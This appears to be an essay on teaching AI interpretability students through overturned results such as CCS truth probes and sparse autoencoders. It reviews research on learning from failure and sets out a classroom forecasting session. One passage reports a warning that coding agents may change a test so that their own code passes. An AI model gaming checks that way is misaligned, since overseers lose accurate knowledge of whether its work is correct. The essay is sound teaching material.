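Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, used cases from real events to teach 59 experienced firefighters who were training to command incidents. One group read versions in which the commander made mistakes with severe consequences, and the other read versions of the same cases in which the commander handled the incident well. They found "some support" for the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from others'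 failures*, report that the firefighters who had read about mistakes were better at identifying problems and chose more suitable actions on a task after the training.

Bledow and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 50 social science students, who listened to five recorded stories told by fictional managers. One story, about an entrepreneur who wants to open a shop selling unusual coffee, has a success version and a failure version that teach the same lesson. In the success version, the entrepreneur pays for a market analysis, learns that students won't pay extra for fancy coffee, and opens in the city center instead of near the university. In the failure version, the entrepreneur skips the analysis, opens near the university, and has to close after a few months.

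After about an hour of this, the students worked on a new case about an advertising agency. Two raters counted how many of the lessons each student applied, without knowing which stories that student had heard. The failure group applied 9.35 on average and the success group 7.47, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations (one standard deviation was about 2.8 lessons). If the scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the failure group did better than the average member of the success group. But with only about 25 students in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2 standard deviations.

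The groups made about the same number of suggestions unrelated to the stories, so the failure group hadn't simply written more. But the failure group had listed more lessons after each story (3.9 against 2.3), which accounted for its advantage on the new case. Bledow and colleagues think bad outcomes make people think harder about what they hear. If so, a teacher might get some of the same benefit by asking harder questions about a success.

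Students who saw their own mistakes as useful learned more from failure stories, and less from success stories, than students who didn't. The results imply that students who saw little value in mistakes learned no more from failure stories than from success stories. A class on overturned results might therefore be least helpful to the students who most need to get used to being wrong.

The longest-running evidence comes from surgery. Bledow and colleagues cite a study of 71 heart and chest surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures over ten years. The surgeons learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes, as measured by deaths among their own patients. The study observed real work but wasn't an experiment, and surgeons usually learn the outcome of an operation much sooner than researchers learn whether a method was worth pursuing.

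### Worked examples with mistakes in them

Education researchers have run many more experiments on worked examples, including examples that contain a deliberate mistake. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared examples containing mistakes with correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. The average benefit was 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. Students gained more when the teacher explained the mistake or asked them to explain it.

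Correct examples have worked better than incorrect ones, at least in mathematics. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 from worked examples of all kinds. Studies that used only correct examples found larger benefits than studies that used incorrect ones, either alone or mixed with correct ones. The 0.48 average isn't directly comparable with the average from Alemdag and colleagues, who often compared mistakes with correct examples, which already work well.

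The two reviews seem to disagree about whether it helps to ask students to explain what they see. Alemdag and colleagues found that it helped when students studied mistakes, while Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when teachers asked for explanations. One possible reason is that students can follow a correct solution without much help, so explaining every step is extra work, but they learn nothing from a mistake until they understand why it is wrong.

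An experiment by Stark, Kopp and Fischer fits this explanation. They gave 153 medical students cases to diagnose, with or without errors in the examples. Some students received detailed feedback and others learned only the correct result. The examples with errors helped mainly when they came with detailed feedback. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added examples with errors to an online fractions tutor for undergraduates and found no benefit, as they report in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*.

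How much people learn from errors also depends on what they already know. In a 2007 experiment on probability problems, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl found that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped students with good prior knowledge to solve unfamiliar problems. Students with poor prior knowledge did better with correct solutions alone, and marking the errors helped only this second group. For a beginner in alignment, the equivalent of a correct solution would be a paper that uses a probe and tests it properly. Someone who has never seen a good control may not understand what was missing from the CCS paper.

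### Whether students have to fail themselves

The objection that taste comes from practice suggests that students need to make their own mistakes. Research on productive failure, in which students try to solve a problem before being taught how, partly supports this. They usually fail, but they seem to learn more from the lesson that follows. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for this order over teaching the method first.

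Several experiments have tested whether studying someone else's failed attempt at a problem can replace making one's own. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples* (2021) reviewed the early evidence, in which studying other students' failed attempts before a lesson seemed better than going straight to the lesson, but not as good as trying the problem oneself. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022), in *Productive versus vicarious failure*, then directly compared studying failed attempts with trying the problem and found that they prepared students equally well. In *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?* (2020), the same team found that watching someone work through a failed attempt was no better than looking at the result. The examples worked better when the person who failed was similar to the student.

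That last finding is a minor problem for teaching with famous cases, because a first-year student may not identify with a leading laboratory. The case might work better if it followed Angsten and Hays, the newcomers who noticed the problem with unbalanced labels while rebuilding CCS.

Other people's failures are also easier to learn from than one's own. In the 2019 paper *Not Learning From Failure*, Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach asked people questions with two possible answers, then told them whether they had chosen correctly. Either response revealed the correct answer, yet people who were told they were wrong remembered less on a later test. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention because failure threatens their self-esteem. People who watched someone else answer learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes. This supports Allchin's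 preference for historical errors over students' own.

People can also learn from their own mistakes. Error management training lets trainees explore a task with little guidance and tells them to expect errors and learn from them. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) found an effect of 0.80 on tasks that differed from the training, well above the average for examples containing other people's mistakes. The comparison is rough because the tasks and control groups differed, but it suggests that few methods work better than practice in which the trainer encourages mistakes. Nanda's short throwaway projects offer similar practice.

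### What happens when students know the ending

Students who study a famous failure usually know how it ended, so it is hard to judge what they would have noticed otherwise. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in a stalemate, and they also rated the outcome they were given as more likely than people who hadn't been told one.

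Fischhoff then asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still gave it too high a probability, so a teacher can't solve the problem by telling students to forget what happened to CCS.

People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A researcher who says today that SAEs never looked promising may be sincere but wrong, so predictions that people wrote down at the time, such as Casper's, are especially useful.

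Warning people about hindsight bias does little. A better remedy is to ask them how things could have turned out differently. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1977 with descriptions of scientific experiments. In one, a researcher injects a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether the virgin rat starts acting like a mother. People told the result of the first trial were more confident that later trials would repeat it than people asked to imagine that result. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have occurred reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

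In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to judge how likely several diagnoses had been for a patient, after telling some of them which was correct. Those who first wrote down one reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias.

Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made hindsight bias worse, while asking for two did not. Thinking of ten is difficult, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was inevitable. For CCS, it is easy to think of two. The models might have contained very few truth-like features, as Burns expected, or the probes might have ignored "Banana" and "Shed".

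A good decision can still have a bad outcome. Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020) describes a review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues, who call a failure spurious when people did the right things and a success spurious when they did the wrong things. Burns and colleagues ran simple baselines and disclosed several limitations, so much of their work counts as a spurious failure. Many of the fluid-flow papers in McGreivy and Hakim's review count as spurious successes, since they reported large gains by using weak baselines. A class that chooses cases for their bad outcomes will include spurious failures and leave out spurious successes, although the successes would teach students more about bad habits.

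### From similar problems to new ones

In the management experiment, students heard about a manager who should have given an employee time to prepare for a difficult meeting. An hour later they had to plan a meeting to dismiss an employee, and scored a point if they remembered to give notice. An equivalent test for a class on CCS would be whether students who learned to ask about an untrained probe also ask for a random network when they read about SAEs. It would be good if they did, but the two problems are very similar. It's much harder to apply the lesson to a paper about whether a model is hiding its intentions, where the student has to work out what a control would be.

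Neal, Godley and colleagues (2006), in *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, found that such lessons can backfire. In their first two experiments, trainees learned to make decisions partly from rules and partly from memories of particular cases. In the third, Neal and colleagues tried to teach trainees when a rule would not apply. The trainees fixated on the conditions the instructions mentioned and became worse at noticing others.

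A student who learns warning signs as a list may find one, such as a missing baseline, and stop looking for other problems. In the study of emergent misalignment that seemed to find a cure, the flaw was that the good answers were longer than the bad ones, which isn't on most people's lists. Students probably need to see many kinds of failure, more than two famous cases can supply.

There is little evidence on how long the lessons last. Some of Stark and colleagues' medical students later took a regular multiple-choice test on diagnosis, and their results suggested that the benefit had lasted, but the test was close to what they had practiced. The effects of the one-hour module for psychology students had mostly worn off after two months.

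Courses on research ethics also resemble the proposal, because they often use real cases to teach scientists judgment. In 2009 Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest average benefit. The more successful courses used cases and had students practice making decisions. In a later study of existing courses, Antes and colleagues found no overall improvement in students' ethical decisions, and some signs of harm. Good cases evidently don't guarantee a good course, so a course on overturned results may not work even if its material is interesting.

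### How to measure an effect on taste

Finding out whether a class improves research taste requires measuring students' taste before and after it. Researchers have recently built several tests of taste for AI models, and people could take versions of them.

One option is to compare students' judgments with those of experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues built a test from pairs of research proposals, keeping only pairs on which researchers felt confident after discussion and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that another researcher would agree with 77 percent of the preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent. Students could take this test in an afternoon, but they would score higher for sharing the opinions of current researchers, which in 2023 might have meant favoring proposals to scale up SAEs.

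*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids asking for opinions. It gave AI models the research literature up to 2025, had them write proposals, and measured how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. This measure is even worse for teaching research taste, because it rewards students for predicting what others will publish. Researchers published a great many SAE papers in 2024, so a student who proposed another SAE paper in 2023 would have scored well, while a student who proposed testing SAEs against linear probes might have scored badly for being early.

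Jaffe and Sherburn used actual results instead. In TasteVal, the person or model being tested describes experiments in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them, so someone with good ideas isn't held back by slow programming. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one specialized AI chip, and the test measures how efficiently the person or model uses that time.

Twenty-four experts attempted the eight tasks, with at least two on each. The strongest began by checking how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A class on overturned results could plausibly teach students to check how much scores vary, which would raise their scores on TasteVal.

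TasteVal still leaves out much of what went wrong with CCS and SAEs. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so nobody had to decide whether a problem was worth solving. Every task also came with a fast, reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. SAE researchers likewise had to choose their own measure of progress, and for years they used reconstruction and sparsity.

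The tasks are also expensive. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages. Asking people to predict the results of experiments without running them is cheaper. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried this with AI models, using 1,173 experiments from their main test. They gave the models a description of each experiment and the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, then compared the models' errors with those of two simple baselines, such as predicting that the score would stay the same. They also repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to estimate the error that no prediction could avoid. The models have closed about half the gap between baseline error and that limit.

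Students could be asked about comparisons in new papers, such as whether a method will beat a linear probe. They would read how the researchers set up the experiment and give a probability that the new method wins. To score a forecast, the teacher squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better.

Suppose there are ten comparisons and the new method wins five:

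- A student who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.
- A student who has become suspicious of everything and says 20 percent every time scores (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34, which is worse than guessing.
- A student who says 70 percent for the five winners and 30 percent for the others scores 0.3² = 0.09.

This would distinguish better judgment from general suspicion. Using papers whose results aren't public yet would rule out hindsight. The control group should spend the same number of hours on small mentored projects, since that is what most students would otherwise do. Some students should retake the test a year later with new papers.

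Such a trial might need many students. By a common rule of thumb, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if each group contains about 16/*d*² people. If the class worked as well as the failure stories did for management students (an effect of 0.67), 36 students per group would be enough. If it worked only as well as the average example with a mistake in it (0.136), each group would need about 865. Running TasteVal on that many students would cost nearly $16 million at the same cost per person as the experts. A single course could detect a large benefit but would probably miss a small one, and a disappointing result from 20 students would be weak evidence that the class doesn't work.

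None of these tests covers how people choose research problems over several years. To study that directly, someone would have to follow both groups of students through their early careers and record which projects they started, which they abandoned and when, and what came of the rest. By then, the students' supervisors, jobs and luck would probably have affected their choices far more than one class.

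## How a class on an overturned result can be run

Several AI safety courses already have students rerun published papers, and others have students argue about them in class. A teacher could build most of a session on truth probing from parts of these courses. The teacher would mainly need to add a step where students commit to a written forecast before they learn whether the paper's result held up.

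### What courses assign now

Northeastern University's course *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) has the clearest pairing of a result with its critique. For the class on SAEs, students read Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet alongside Heap and colleagues' study of SAEs trained on random networks. One student summarizes the reading, another points out its strengths, and a third criticizes it. Later in the term, a class on cautionary results about explanations comes two days before one on more optimistic findings.

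BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses in AI safety, takes a more general approach. In its *Unit 6*, students read an introduction to Anthropic's SAE work along with *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay that questions whether interpretability as a whole is useful. MAIA, a student group at MIT, lists the same essay ahead of the SAE papers, which it leaves for further reading. The essay dates from 2023, before researchers had compared SAEs with strong baselines, so it can teach students that interpretability has critics but not how a comparison with a baseline affected a particular claim.

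Students elsewhere may learn about SAEs without reading any critique of them. UChicago's spring 2026 course on language models lists three papers for its class on superposition and SAEs, the latest from 2024, and none is a critique, though the course does pair a famous paper about where models store facts with a later challenge to it. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, lists only *Towards Monosemanticity* for its week on SAEs. BlueDot's technical course offers the Claude 3 Sonnet paper as optional reading in *Unit 4* and lists no critique of SAEs beside it.

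Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) also listed mostly original SAE papers, but that class met in February 2025, before Google DeepMind announced its disappointing results. Its debates are more useful to copy than its reading list. A presenter has at most eight minutes to summarize a paper, two critics attack it, two proponents defend it, and then everyone joins in. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing have to say which experiment is missing.

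The audience at Princeton also scores each paper before and after the debate, on the scale that conference reviewers use. A change in the score shows that someone was persuasive, but not that the new score is more accurate. To check its accuracy, the class would need a paper whose later history the teacher already knows.

Students in Stanford's CS 120 earn a twelfth of their grade from two peer reviews, which gives them some graded practice at criticism (Stanford, 2025). Students in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) rated the course 4.43 out of 5, against a department average of 3.99 (Harvard, 2025). But the head teaching assistant reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that many would have liked more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. The interpretability class was well suited to such debate because its guests included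 Neel Nanda and Leo Gao, who disagree about where the field should go.

### Teaching by reproducing papers

Harvard's class used assignments based on replication. Applicants had to reproduce an emergent misalignment result to get into the class. For the midterm, students replicated one of five safety papers with a small change, such as a different model or different prompts. The head teaching assistant thinks many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities are well placed to find out when such results stop holding.

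The University of Amsterdam's *Successful FACT-AI course leads to student awards* (2022) describes a course in which the grade depends on replicating a paper from a leading machine learning conference. Students then submit their reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which accepted 23 reports in 2021, 9 of them from this course. Undergraduates at the University of Siegen (2025) also rebuilt the experiments in recent papers over a semester and published their findings. These results show that students can produce competent replications, but not that they become better at judging papers they haven't rerun.

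CCS gets high accuracy on ordinary prompts, so replication alone wouldn't expose the problem with it. Students would learn much more by changing the experiment, such as by adding a random word to the prompts or making most of the correct answers "No".

A second Amsterdam course, the University of Amsterdam's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025), has groups apply existing tools, including SAEs, to the same small model without consulting each other, then compare their discoveries at a fair. If two groups explain the same behavior differently, they have a good reason to ask what evidence would decide between the explanations.

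ARENA, a five-week training program in London, teaches interpretability through coding exercises. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (McDougall, 2024) outlined its SAE exercises at the time. Participants learned to interpret latents, trace circuits, and train and evaluate SAEs, but the outline doesn't mention comparing an SAE with a simple probe. The following spring, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, published Google DeepMind's negative results with Smith and colleagues.

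The newer exercises focus more on failure. *New ARENA material* (McDougall, 2026) describes replications of two papers that train probes to detect truth and deception. In another exercise, participants work out why a steering experiment failed. ARENA reports that its 26 participants in summer 2026 rated their own interpretability skills 3.7 out of 10 before the program and 6.4 after it. Those ratings measure confidence, so they are weak evidence of whether participants would spot a missing baseline.

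*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues for replacing most of ARENA's exercises with four one-week research sprints, on the grounds that new researchers mainly lack hands-on research skills. This is the objection from practice again. At MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors, Nanda's scholars in winter 2023–24 followed a month-long curriculum that ended in a research sprint, which helped decide who continued. A class on an overturned result would fit easily into the weeks before a sprint like that.

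### Failure stories that nobody can check

A teacher looking for ready-made examples may come across Tsugrii's *The Failure Museum*, a chapter of an online interpretability book with 14 short stories about research that went wrong. In one, a team drafts a paper about a "deception circuit" in a language model. A colleague points out that the same parts of the model respond to any confident statement, true or false. The team builds a dataset in which confidence and truth vary separately, and the signal disappears.

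The deception circuit story is a very good one, but it may not be true. Tsugrii says the stories come from papers, blog posts and discussions but doesn't name the papers or researchers, so students can't check what the team measured or whether they disagreed with their colleague. A class about believing results too easily should use examples that students can check.

Teachers can still use the stories as puzzles if they present them as hypothetical. They could read the first half of the deception story aloud and ask what else might produce the same finding. They should be more careful with the museum's verdicts. One entry says that researchers who studied single neurons had chosen the wrong unit of analysis and that this motivated SAEs, but whether SAEs find the right units is still an open question.

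### A session on truth probing

The session below takes two hours and 45 minutes, the length of a class at Harvard. Beforehand, students should work through one paper that uses a probe and tests it properly, since beginners tend to learn more from correct examples. They then read the CCS paper and nothing else. They shouldn't discuss it with an AI model, which may well know what later work found. The teacher tells them that some of the paper's claims held up and others didn't, without saying how many.

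**Forecasts (35 minutes).** Students first write down the paper's main claims in their own words, with the probability that each will hold and an experiment that would test it. Princeton's rule applies here, so they have to name the data, the comparison and the score that would change their mind, rather than just write "test it on more data".

The teacher collects these before handing everyone the same list of predictions, because the list reveals ideas that took researchers months to think of. Students see the left-hand column and give each prediction a probability.

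| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Other teams will also get high accuracy from CCS on ordinary prompts | True |
| Untrained probes, scored the same way as CCS, will stay below 60 percent on every dataset | False |
| A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets will do about as well as separate ones | True |
| If a second CCS probe has to avoid the first one's direction, average accuracy will fall by at least 10 points | False |
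| CCS will still judge movie reviews well on a 70-billion-parameter model when each prompt ends in one of two random words | False |
| A supervised probe will still judge those reviews well | True |

**Baselines (50 minutes).** Students get saved, normalized activations from one easy dataset and one hard one. For the untrained probe, they draw random weights and score the probe on the better of its two labelings, as for CCS. They repeat this 100 times because a single random probe may score well by chance.

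For the clustering baseline, students sort the questions by the top principal component of the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations, as Burns and colleagues did. Those who have read the paper's table will expect the result, but writing the few lines of code themselves will show them how well such a simple method does.

**Second forecasts (10 minutes).** Students revise their probabilities for the five predictions they haven't just tested.

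**Critiques and replies (35 minutes).** Half the class reads extracts from Farquhar and colleagues. The other half reads Fabien Roger's experiments and Collin Burns's replies to them. Each half explains its reading to the other, and then each student picks the reply from Burns they find most convincing. One good choice is his point that twenty different probes may all sort the statements in the same way. Students who can't find a good reply have probably decided in advance that the paper was bad.

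**Scoring (35 minutes).** The teacher reveals the outcomes, and students score both sets of forecasts by averaging the squared errors. Suppose a student first gave the five remaining predictions, in order, 90, 50, 70, 60 and 80 percent. The score is

(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.2²)/5 = 0.23

After running the baselines, the student lowers only the two false predictions, from 70 and 60 percent to 40 percent each, and the score improves to 0.12. If the student had instead lowered all five predictions by 20 points, the score would still be 0.23. Five predictions are far too few for grading, but they're enough to show a class the difference between doubting the right claims and doubting all of them.

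Students then return to the experiments they proposed at the start. Those who asked for an untrained probe noticed something the paper lacked, and those who asked for a distracting feature in the prompts had the idea behind the critique by Farquhar and colleagues. Before leaving, each student writes down two other ways the results could have turned out, which helps reduce hindsight bias.

The following week, the class goes through the same steps with a different paper, and the teacher doesn't say whether it held up. Emergent misalignment is a good choice because its main claim did. Because the paper is famous, the teacher should ask who already knows the outcome and leave those students' forecasts out of the class average. A less famous paper would work better, if the teacher can find one where it's clear enough whether the result held up. If the course runs every year, the second paper should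 change, since past students may tell new ones the outcome.

### Announcing the failure first

A lecturer could cover the same material in twenty minutes by explaining CCS, saying that it failed, and showing the random-word experiment. Students would learn the facts more reliably this way, and those who have never trained a probe would find it easier to follow. The two designs differ mainly in the objections they answer.

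| Objection | Lecture | Forecasts first |
|---|---|---|
| Taste comes from practice | No answer, because students make no decisions | Partial answer. Students choose experiments and get feedback within hours, but someone else chose the problem |
| Failures look obvious afterwards | No answer, and warning students does little | Good answer for students who don't know the ending |
| Students learn to dismiss papers | Likely to make this worse if every example failed | Partial answer, from predictions that came true and a second paper |
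| Students apply old failures to new systems | Good answer if the lecturer gives models, tasks and dates | Needs the same information at the end |
| The class embarrasses the researchers | Depends on the lecturer | Partial answer, because students read the replies and try to defend the work |

Research on productive failure supports letting students try a problem before teaching them the method. But that research used problems with known solutions, and the advantage may be smaller for a messy research paper. The forecasting session also takes eight times as long as the lecture, and a student could spend the extra time on a small project.

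A lecture probably suits most of the SAE case better, because the verdicts differ so much from claim to claim. Students could still forecast whether an SAE probe beats an ordinary probe on a few datasets, run the comparison, and then hear the rest of the case as a lecture.

### Computing, preparation and coding agents

The truth-probing session needs little computing power. GPT-J has 4,096 activations per layer at each token, so one layer's activations for 1,000 questions in two versions take up 1,000 × 2 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 33 megabytes. The teacher runs the model once and shares the file, and students can then train linear probes on a laptop.

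Larger replications aren't very expensive either. Harvard instructor Boaz Barak arranged to reimburse each group up to about $50 for small projects and $500 for final ones, and most students used much less. The cloud company Modal donated computing to every student at UChicago. People on BlueDot Impact's project sprint can apply for grants, according to its *Technical AI Safety Project*.

Staff time is harder to find. The head teaching assistant at Harvard spent a lot of time on the course and thinks its success depended on staff who were willing to do that. *How ARENA course material gets made* recommends replicating a paper before turning it into exercises. For CCS, that means the teacher should run the untrained probes before class, because if random weights do badly on the chosen datasets, students will learn the opposite of what the teacher intended.

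Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, let a class rerun many more experiments than it could a few years ago. Harvard encouraged students to use AI and expected more ambitious projects in return. UChicago also allows AI tools if students disclose them, and encourages heavy use on projects. With an agent's help, students could train a CCS probe on lopsided labels or try the random words on an open model.

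Coding agents change what a teacher can sensibly grade. The Harvard course asked students to recreate a paper's main figure because that is hard to do and easy to check. It also required a twist, so students couldn't simply run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the existing program. The head teaching assistant suspects that AI tools may eventually make even this too easy. McDougall warns that agents write good first drafts but may later change a test so that their own code passes. ARENA's failed steering experiment is meant to build the understanding students need to catch such problems.

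A truth-probing class could include a similar trap. The teacher hands out code, supposedly written by an agent, that scores CCS on the better of its two labelings but scores each random probe on only one. The random probes then average about 50 percent accuracy, and CCS looks much better than it is. The program runs without errors, so students will find the problem only if they ask whether both methods had the same advantage, which an agent may not check for them.

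### Fair treatment and dated verdicts

A researcher discussing their own mistake may be the best model for how to discuss someone else's. *Probing* (2026), a set of slides from a Northeastern course, covers a study of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The researchers wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board. Linear probes did badly, so they used more complex ones. David Bau, whose lab runs the course, worked on that study, and the slides use "we" to describe it, followed by a question for the class: "What is wrong with this?"

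Nanda later found that linear probes worked well for classifying pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. The slides then introduce Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Students see a respected researcher treat a missed possibility as an ordinary part of research. Barak encouraged something similar at Harvard, where students presented short experiments each week. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he writes that hearing about dead ends may be even more useful to researchers than seeing the finished product.

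Most teachers won't have worked on CCS, but they can still be fair to the people who did. They can point out that Burns and colleagues published the simple baselines and disclosed how they chose the labels, and they can assign Burns's replies in full instead of summarizing them. They could also invite one of the researchers. They should consider carefully whether to record the discussion, since a few students at Harvard felt that recording discouraged candid debate.

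Some critics have been both fair and funny. After Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the steering study by Wu and colleagues, the adviser of one of the study's authors wrote a rap mocking SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone* reports that, for balance, the adviser then added a second verse mocking causal interpretability.

That exchange also shows how quickly a lesson can go out of date. A teacher who prepared a class on steering in 2025 would have said that simple baselines beat SAEs, and would have had to revise that in 2026. Verdicts can also become more negative. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* described its findings as "substantially more negative" than the same team's earlier ones. A class that used only the earlier post would have given too favorable a view of SAEs.

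Each verdict on the handout should therefore list its date, the models and tasks it is based on, and the strongest reply so far. To keep the handout current, one group of students could search each year for papers that cite the original result or its critics, and propose changes to the table of outcomes. A group that wants to change "False" to "Disputed" should have to name the experiment that justifies the change.
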